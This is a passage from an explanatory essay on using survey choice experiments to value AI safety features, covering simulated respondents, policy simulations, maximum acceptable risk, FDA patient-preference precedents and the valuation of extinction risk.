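The Swiss study is strong evidence that surveys can identify what drives real decisions, even on a sensitive topic and more than ten years later. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The respondents had made such decisions before, and the leaflets contained nearly the same information as the survey. Few people have compared AI agents by their safety tests, and real buyers also see advertising, ask colleagues and try the product. Yamamoto himself told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack. When a survey covers unfamiliar AI risks, the study gives more reason to trust its ranking of well-understood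 attributes than its estimate of the value of preventing an unprecedented disaster.

### Choices among AI systems that people have used

The closest evidence about AI comes from *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), in which people played a computer game, collecting moving targets with an AI teammate. Each participant played with two of five AI agents and chose a favorite, first with one density of targets and then with another. One agent followed its own best plan and ignored the human's actions. The others adjusted to the human, for example by avoiding targets the human was already chasing.

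When targets were scarce, teams scored highest with the agent that ignored its partner, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings. They chose another agent, which produced almost the same team score, in 65% of its pairings. In the researchers' model, neither the human's score nor the AI's noticeably affected choices. People preferred agents that left them a more equal share of the points, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that stole their targets.

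A survey that described AI agents only by their performance would have missed these reasons. But the experiment didn't measure hypothetical bias, because it didn't compare these choices with choices made from descriptions alone. A follow-up could ask half the participants to choose from a table before they play and the other half to choose afterwards. The same design would work for office agents, since buyers may value human approval highly in a survey but tire of approving every email.

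Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they wanted from AI assistants with how they rated real answers. The data covered 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who gave an attribute high priority gave higher ratings to models that other users perceived as strong on it. But they didn't favor answers that scored higher on text measures meant to capture the same attribute. Features the survey didn't ask about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as these measures were.

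These were importance ratings, not conjoint choices, so the mismatch could be smaller in a choice experiment with concrete levels. People's general priorities didn't predict how they would treat length, but those who asked for shorter answers in written feedback did give less credit for it. This suggests that a concrete level such as "refuses 10 in 1,000 harmless requests" would predict behavior better than "cautious".

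### Do people have these preferences before the survey?

All these checks assume that respondents already have preferences to measure. As Chen and colleagues note, psychologists have found that people often construct preferences when asked for them. This seems likely in surveys about AI safety, because many respondents will never have thought about incident logs.

Consistent answers alone don't show that survey choices can be trusted. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey about political candidates after about a week, people made the same choice 79.5% of the time, similar to the rate after a few minutes. But someone who forms an opinion in the first task and sticks to it will look just as consistent as someone who has held it for years.

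Changes in respondents' choices during the survey are more informative. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents favored government rules more strongly after the first topic, but their preference for safety did not change significantly. Perhaps many already wanted safety but worked out who should provide it during the survey.

*Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs* (An and Zhu, 2026) is a registered experiment that tests this more directly. The study, led by Chinese university researchers, concerns AI systems that manage traffic. Respondents rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy from 1 to 9. About 1,800 then make two choices between systems that differ on these attributes, while 200 others read a neutral description. Afterward, everyone rates the three values again. The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, lists an end date of December 31, 2026 and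 contains no results.

If the ratings change more among those who made choices, the survey will have altered the priorities it was meant to measure. The cause could be the choosing or the reading, since only that group sees the systems' data collection practices. Adding a third group that reads the same profiles without choosing would show whether the choosing itself matters. Because the control group is small, comparing its 200 people with the other 1,800 is only as precise as comparing two groups of 360.

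Preferences that people form during a survey can still be useful. A legislator may care more about what citizens want after considering the trade-offs than about their first reaction, but a vendor forecasting next month's sales needs the preferences that buyers will have when they shop. Surveying the same people again some weeks later would help both by showing whether they still make the same trade-offs.

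### Language models as respondents

Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old office manager, and ask it to choose as that person would. This is cheap, and it would be especially attractive for studying groups that are hard to recruit, such as regulators.

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on six published conjoint studies. They had five language models simulate the original respondents, using their demographic details and showing the models the same profiles.

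| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each level appeared in chosen profiles | Similar in every case |
| Direction of AMCEs | Usually right |
| Size of AMCEs | Often wrong by 5 points or more on average |
| How effects varied with other attributes or between groups | Less accurate than the AMCEs |
| Choices of individual people | Below the required accuracy in every case |

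The first result is less impressive than it looks, because with a two-level attribute, a model that chose at random would also pass the researchers' distance test, even if 80% of the profiles people chose had the same level. The error in the AMCEs is more informative, because 5 points is about the size of a typical AMCE in such studies. The results also depended on the language model, and differences between models were often larger than sampling error.

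Hung and colleagues used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and avoided models that reason at length before answering. Newer models may do better. But the original studies were probably in the models' training data, so some of the agreement may come from memory. A fair test would require running the simulation before the human results are public.

Other tests found that simulated people are too simple. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), two models played 14,000 respondents to a European survey. The simulated answers varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that four models made the differences between groups two to four times too large. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated copies predicted less than 60% of individual choices, while guessing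 between two options would get 50%. The copies also missed the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

A simulation is therefore a poor way to find out whether developers and users disagree, or whether two safeguards overlap. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) proposes building simulated customers from real customers' product reviews, but a safeguard that isn't on the market has no reviews. Simulated answers to questions about AI might also reflect how companies trained the model more than what the public wants. No language model that Mitic and colleagues tested put autonomy or helpfulness first, although many people did.

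Simulation is more useful before the real survey. A researcher can use it to find confusing instructions or roughly predict which attributes will dominate. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model to guess a traveler's willingness to pay from a short description, as a starting point when no choices are available yet. A similar guess could help choose the tasks for a survey of office buyers. If the guess were wrong, the survey would be less efficient, but the results would still come from real people.

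### Checks for a published study

1. **Repeated task.** Look for the share of people who gave the same answer twice. If it was 75%, the corrected AMCEs are about 40% larger than the uncorrected ones.
2. **Position.** The researchers should have placed the profiles at random and reported how often people chose the first.
3. **Ignored attributes.** A small average effect could mean that everyone cares a little or that many people never looked. Check whether the study tried to separate the two.
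4. **Size of risks.** A reduction eight times as large should be worth much more. If the study didn't test this, don't rely on its value per error or per life.
5. **Consequences.** Check whether any choices were real, or whether respondents at least received a reminder of their budget.
6. **Respondents.** They should resemble the people who will make the actual decision, and ideally have made similar ones before.
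7. **Type of claim.** Trust a trade-off between two attributes more than a forecast of how many people will buy a product or support a law.
8. **Simulated answers.** If a language model supplied any of the data, look for a comparison with real people on the same quantity that the study reports.

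## From estimates to a decision

A legislator needs more than a list of part-worths to predict the effects of a testing rule, because buyers choose among whole agents and can also choose none. Suppose the market has two office agents, neither independently tested. One asks for human approval and costs $40 a month, while the other acts on its own and costs $20. The legislature then requires independent testing, and both vendors raise their monthly prices by $10 to pay for it.

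A policy simulation predicts what buyers would choose before and after such a change. The analyst adds up each agent's utility, including the interaction term, and converts the totals into shares with the logit formula. The "Neither" option keeps its utility of −1.0 from the earlier example.

| Option | Utility before | Share before | Utility after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with human approval | −0.6 | 40% | −0.7 | 32% |
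| Agent without human approval | −0.8 | 33% | −0.4 | 44% |
| Neither | −1.0 | 27% | −1.0 | 24% |

The rule gets every agent tested, but it also moves buyers towards the agent that acts without approval, because they value the test more on that agent. Buyers pay $10 a month for the test on either agent, but it is worth $20 to them on that agent and only $7.50 on the other. A model without the interaction would add the same value to both agents and predict no shift between them. A legislator who saw the simulation might decide to require human approval as well.

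The simulation has the same weaknesses as the survey and the logit it is built on. The predicted share for "neither" is the least reliable figure, because surveys are poor at forecasting how many people will buy anything at all. If tastes vary, the analyst should calculate the shares from each person's part-worths and then average those shares. Vendors may also respond in ways nobody modeled, for example by dropping human approval to save money.

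A simulation also needs facts that preference surveys cannot supply, such as how many errors a tested agent makes. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, took the effects of epilepsy drugs from clinical trials and the importance of each effect from choice experiments, then combined them into an expected utility for each drug. An AI regulator could likewise take error rates from a testing laboratory and the weights from a survey.

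### How many extra errors people would accept

Willingness to pay expresses a safeguard's value in dollars. When an option's drawback is a risk, the corresponding measure is maximum acceptable risk, which is the added risk that exactly offsets a given benefit.

Suppose a more capable agent can also do the office's bookkeeping, which raises buyers' utility by 0.9, while each extra serious error per 1,000 tasks lowers it by 0.3 (both numbers are invented). The maximum acceptable risk is 0.9/0.3 = 3 extra errors per 1,000 tasks, the point at which choices split evenly between the two agents. With two extra errors, the more capable agent's utility is 0.3 higher than the other's, and with four it is 0.3 lower.

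Like willingness to pay, this is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. Suppose the standard errors are 0.15 for the capability gain and 0.06 for the errors, and the two estimates are independent. A common approximation gives the ratio a standard error of

3 × √((0.15/0.9)² + (0.06/0.3)²) = 0.78

and a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5. Fieller's method is more accurate. For each candidate number of errors r, the analyst tests whether 0.9 − 0.3r differs significantly from zero, given its standard error of √(0.15² + 0.06²r²), and keeps every r that the test doesn't reject. The interval then runs from 1.8 to 5.3. It is lopsided because the ratio grows quickly as the denominator shrinks. If the standard error for the errors were 0.16 instead of 0.06, the interval would have no upper limit, since the data could not rule out that buyers don't mind errors at all.

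A cautious regulator will care most about the lower end of the interval. If the interval starts at 1.8 extra errors per 1,000 tasks, it supports allowing one, even though the best estimate is three.

The answer also depends on how many errors the agent already makes. Suppose the survey showed agents with 1, 5 and 10 errors, and each extra error lowers utility by 0.40 between 1 and 5 but only 0.22 between 5 and 10. The average is still 0.3, but the bookkeeping feature would offset 2.25 extra errors on an agent that now makes one and about four on an agent that now makes five. The survey can't be used to measure the effect of an eleventh error, because no respondent saw an agent with more than ten. Dividing a benefit worth 3.6 by the average would give 12 acceptable extra errors, but no respondent's choices support that number. FDA calls such extrapolation "generally not considered a valid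 practice" in its current guidance on medical devices, as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells in *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*.

### How a safety regulator has used such figures

The FDA is the best precedent for a regulator that wants to use choice experiments about risk. *Patient Preference Information* (2016) describes a study of weight-loss devices that the agency sponsored. More than 500 obese Americans from an online panel chose between devices that differed in how much weight patients lost and for how long, the risk of death, side effects, the type of surgery and other features. The researchers sampled people across the range of body mass index and allowed for the fact that some patients were much more willing to take risks than others.

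They turned the results into a spreadsheet that calculates how much benefit would offset a device's risks. It calculated, for example, that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years. According to *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (2013), the spreadsheet gives confidence intervals and works for any device the study's features can describe. It therefore couldn't be used for a device with a kind of harm the survey left out.

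In January 2015, FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in the nerve between the brain and the stomach. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces FDA's summary of the trial, which randomly assigned 239 patients to the treatment or to a sham device. After a year, the treated group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the sham group 15.9%. The difference of 8.5 points was statistically significant, but the trial plan required evidence of a difference of at least 10. The device also missed its other effectiveness target, because only 52.5% of treated patients lost at least a fifth of their excess weight, short of the required 55%. It met the safety target, with related serious adverse events in 3.7% of patients against a limit of 15%.

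*Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from the research institute that worked with FDA on the preference study, reports that this was the first time FDA had considered such evidence in an approval. The device had failed its trial, but the survey showed that a group of patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss it was expected to provide. FDA also considered the trial itself and an advisory panel's recommendations, as the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reported. It is unclear how much the survey changed the decision. FDA also required the manufacturer to follow at least 100 patients for five years, so it did not treat the patients' willingness to accept the risks as settling the matter.

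In March 2026, FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on patient preference studies. Submitting these studies is still voluntary, but the new guidance covers a device's whole life, from early design to enforcement after it is on sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes two real cases from the guidance. In one, a study of 142 patients helped a manufacturer get permission to market a dialysis machine for home use with no caregiver present. The patients were willing to accept the extra risk because treatment became easier to get. In the other, a survey of parents determined which outcome a trial of ear tubes for children would use to measure effectiveness. FDA warns that it may give little weight to a study that omits an important benefit or risk, and it tells companies to leave out attributes irrelevant to its decisions, such as cost. Hogan Lovells adds that the record of FDA relying on preference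 studies is still limited.

Preferences also can't replace evidence that a device is safe. *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (Ho, Saha and colleagues, 2016) describes them as additional evidence, most useful when benefits and risks are nearly balanced, when patients disagree, or when the technology is new. If patients disagree, FDA may limit approval to those for whom the benefits outweigh the risks. In a hypothetical example from the 2016 guidance, FDA approves a knee implant only for patients with the worst pain, because only they gain more than the minimum benefit that surveyed patients required. If no identifiable group meets the legal standard, FDA refuses approval whatever the survey found.

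### What would carry over to AI

An AI regulator could copy much of this procedure. It could agree on the attributes with a developer before the survey, insist that they match what safety tests measure, and use the results mainly in close cases. It would also need its own legal standard, because otherwise the survey results would become the standard.

The biggest difference is in who bears the risk. A patient who accepts a risky implant risks their own health, but an office that buys an error-prone agent also risks harming customers whose data the agent leaks and strangers who receive its emails. In the bookkeeping example, buyers who consider only the harm to their office accept three extra errors in exchange for the gain. If each error harms outsiders as much as it harms the office, the gain offsets only 1.5 errors.

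Approving an agent only for people willing to accept its risks fails for the same reason. A regulator can reserve a knee implant for patients with severe pain, but it can't confine an agent's mistakes to people who agreed to accept them. The parents in the ear-tube study chose for somebody else, but parents usually care much more about their child's welfare than an office buyer cares about a stranger's. A regulator would also have to survey the outsiders about an agent that they don't own and that does no bookkeeping for them.

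Cost would need different treatment too. FDA can ignore it because its decisions concern health, but a legislature deciding whether to require independent tests has to consider their cost. The evidence about risk is also weaker for many AI harms. The Maestro trial estimated the rate of serious adverse events with a confidence interval, but no trial can do this for an agent's chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

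### Majorities and averages

Even if a survey includes everyone a rule affects, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. Suppose three people value a rule at +0.2 each and two value it at −0.6 each. The rule would win a majority vote but fail a test of average utility, because the mean is (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.6)/5 = −0.12.

The average accounts for how strongly people feel, but only if a unit of utility means the same for everybody. If the two opponents had simply answered three times as consistently as the supporters, their value on the supporters' scale would be −0.2, and the mean would be +0.04. Converting the values to dollars removes this problem, but people who can easily spare money then count for more.

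Political scientists have argued over whether the AMCE shows what a majority prefers. In the earlier example, the incident log has an AMCE of −5 percentage points, although 60 of 100 buyers like it.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik traced such reversals to the way the AMCE combines people's preferences. It works like a Borda count, a voting system in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option it beats. Two yes-or-no attributes make four possible agents. On average, an agent with a log gains one point from each of the 60 buyers, who choose mainly by the independent test, and loses two points from each of the other 40, who avoid a log whenever they can. That gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points, and dividing by the four agents gives −5%. The minority outweighs the majority because its choices depend more on the log.

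Abramson and colleagues also showed how to calculate what share of people could prefer a feature, given its AMCE. Suppose every buyer has a fixed ranking of the agents and either likes or dislikes the log regardless of what else an agent offers. With an AMCE of −5 points, between 27% and 60% of buyers could like the log. A third yes-or-no attribute widens the range to between 12% and 72%. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey had eight possible laws and found a 12.5-point preference for safety over innovation. Under the same assumptions, between 38% and 98% of its respondents could prefer safety. The extremes are unlikely, but the AMCE alone can't rule them out.

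Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023) that the AMCE does mix the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, and that it should. Real candidates almost never differ in only one respect, so a feature that a minority strongly dislikes can lose a candidate more votes than it gains from a majority that mildly likes it. The AMCE measures the feature's effect on the candidate's expected vote share. In the example, a vendor that adds a log to its agent will lose five points of its share on average, even though 60% of people like logs.

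The two sides mostly disagree about which question matters. For a referendum only on whether to require incident logs, the right figure is the share of people who prefer logs. For a party deciding whether to put the requirement in its platform, or a vendor deciding whether to publish a log, the AMCE is better if the survey's mix of profiles resembles the real one. Neither figure measures how much people would gain or lose. "Intensity" in the AMCE only means how often a feature outweighs the others in the survey.

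An AMCE near zero is especially easy to misread. Ham and colleagues point out that researchers often take a narrow confidence interval around zero as proof that an attribute doesn't matter. In the immigration experiment, an immigrant's country of origin made little difference on average, but it may have mattered to respondents with strongly ethnocentric views. A legislator told only that people were indifferent could be surprised by opposition to a rule.

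### How much each group should count

The same problem arises between groups. Suppose a testing rule is worth $5 a month to each of 2,000 users in a survey and costs each of 50 developers $40 a month. The rule's average value across all 2,050 people is $3.90 a month. If users and developers each get half the weight, the average is −$17.50.

The choices don't show which calculation is right. Weighting each group by its number of respondents is a poor solution, because that number reflects how easy they were to recruit. An analyst can instead report the weight at which the decision changes. Here the rule has a positive value as long as developers get less than a ninth of the total weight. Legislators can then debate whether developers deserve more than that, which is easier to do in public than debating a weight hidden in a model.

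The FDA made such a choice when it asked for preference studies to focus on patients rather than health professionals. It can defend this on the grounds that patients live with the results. For AI systems, the same argument would favor surveying the people exposed to an agent's errors, who might be neither its users nor its developers.

### Rights and uninformed answers

Adding up preferences can justify treating a few people badly. Suppose a government could save each of a million taxpayers $1 a year by abolishing appeals against an AI system that decides on welfare benefits. Each year the system wrongly refuses a thousand people, who would each have paid $500 to appeal. Abolishing appeals therefore produces a net gain of $500,000 a year. Anyone who regards the appeal as a right will say this sum is irrelevant, because rights exist to protect people when others would gain from ignoring their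 interests.

A government can accept this objection and still use choice experiments if it first decides what every option must include. A survey about benefits decisions could guarantee an appeal in every option and vary how long it takes and whether one person or a panel hears it. But the survey can't determine which features should be guaranteed. Some respondents will refuse to give up an appeal whatever they are offered in return, which shows that they see it as a right, but it could still be a right even if most respondents would give it up, particularly if few of them will ever need it.

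Another objection is that most people know too little about AI for their trade-offs to guide policy. The FDA faces a similar problem, and its 2016 guidance gives weight to the preferences of "reasonable and well-informed patients". When patients complete a survey on their own, the guidance recommends giving them a tutorial and a quiz before the choices, and keeping the quiz results as evidence that they understood. An AI survey could do the same. Respondents don't need to know how likely an agent is to make an error if the survey states the rate and asks only how much errors matter to them.

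This works less well when experts disagree about the rate, because researchers still have to give respondents a figure. They could randomly assign different expert estimates to different respondents and see whether the trade-offs change. Excluding people who fail a quiz is also less justified for a regulator than for a company. A company can reasonably ignore customers who misunderstood its product, but citizens can vote whether or not they understand AI. If a regulator does exclude everyone who fails, it should at least report how the results change.

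### Risks of extinction

The method is hardest to apply when the risk is that everyone dies. Economists usually price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even without counting the welfare of future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the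 United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In the published comment *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more but questions whether the benchmarks fit. Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Also, people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves and their own country, while a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects the whole world but pays the full cost. Other countries may then wait for it to pay, or even take more risks with AI because they need the economic gains.

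Chevalier tests the calculation against spending on asteroid defense, another case in which one country's efforts protect everyone. The United States has spent about $3 billion on it, by a generous estimate. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk, lowering the chance of an asteroid killing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,080 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same comparison is $7.5 million.

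The tenfold gap depends heavily on the guess about how much risk the program removed. If it had removed only a tenth of the risk, the implied value would be about $3.7 million. The gap also doesn't show that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defense should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it. Low spending could mean that voters don't understand tiny probabilities, or that each country hopes another will pay. As with the polls on AI safety, though, support for the goal is weak evidence of what people would give up for it.

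Jones's calculation also takes the price people would pay to avoid small risks and applies it to much larger ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk can't necessarily pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1% risk, because $100,000 may be more than they have. By FDA's standard for preference studies, this would be an extrapolation far beyond the levels tested. That makes the exact percentage of GDP doubtful, but the case for spending more holds even if the estimate is much too high. With Chevalier's lower value of $0.75 million, avoiding a 1% risk would still be worth $7,500 per person.

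Reversing the calculation, to get an acceptable risk from a benefit, is much more dangerous. If AI were expected to give each person a benefit worth $5,000, dividing by $10 million would give a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 2,000, and a government might take this as permission to accept a 1-in-2,000 chance of human extinction. But people who accept a risk to themselves have not agreed to impose it on everyone else, including those who would refuse and those not yet born. A choice experiment could still help a government that has already set a limit on such a risk, by showing which ways of meeting the limit people prefer.
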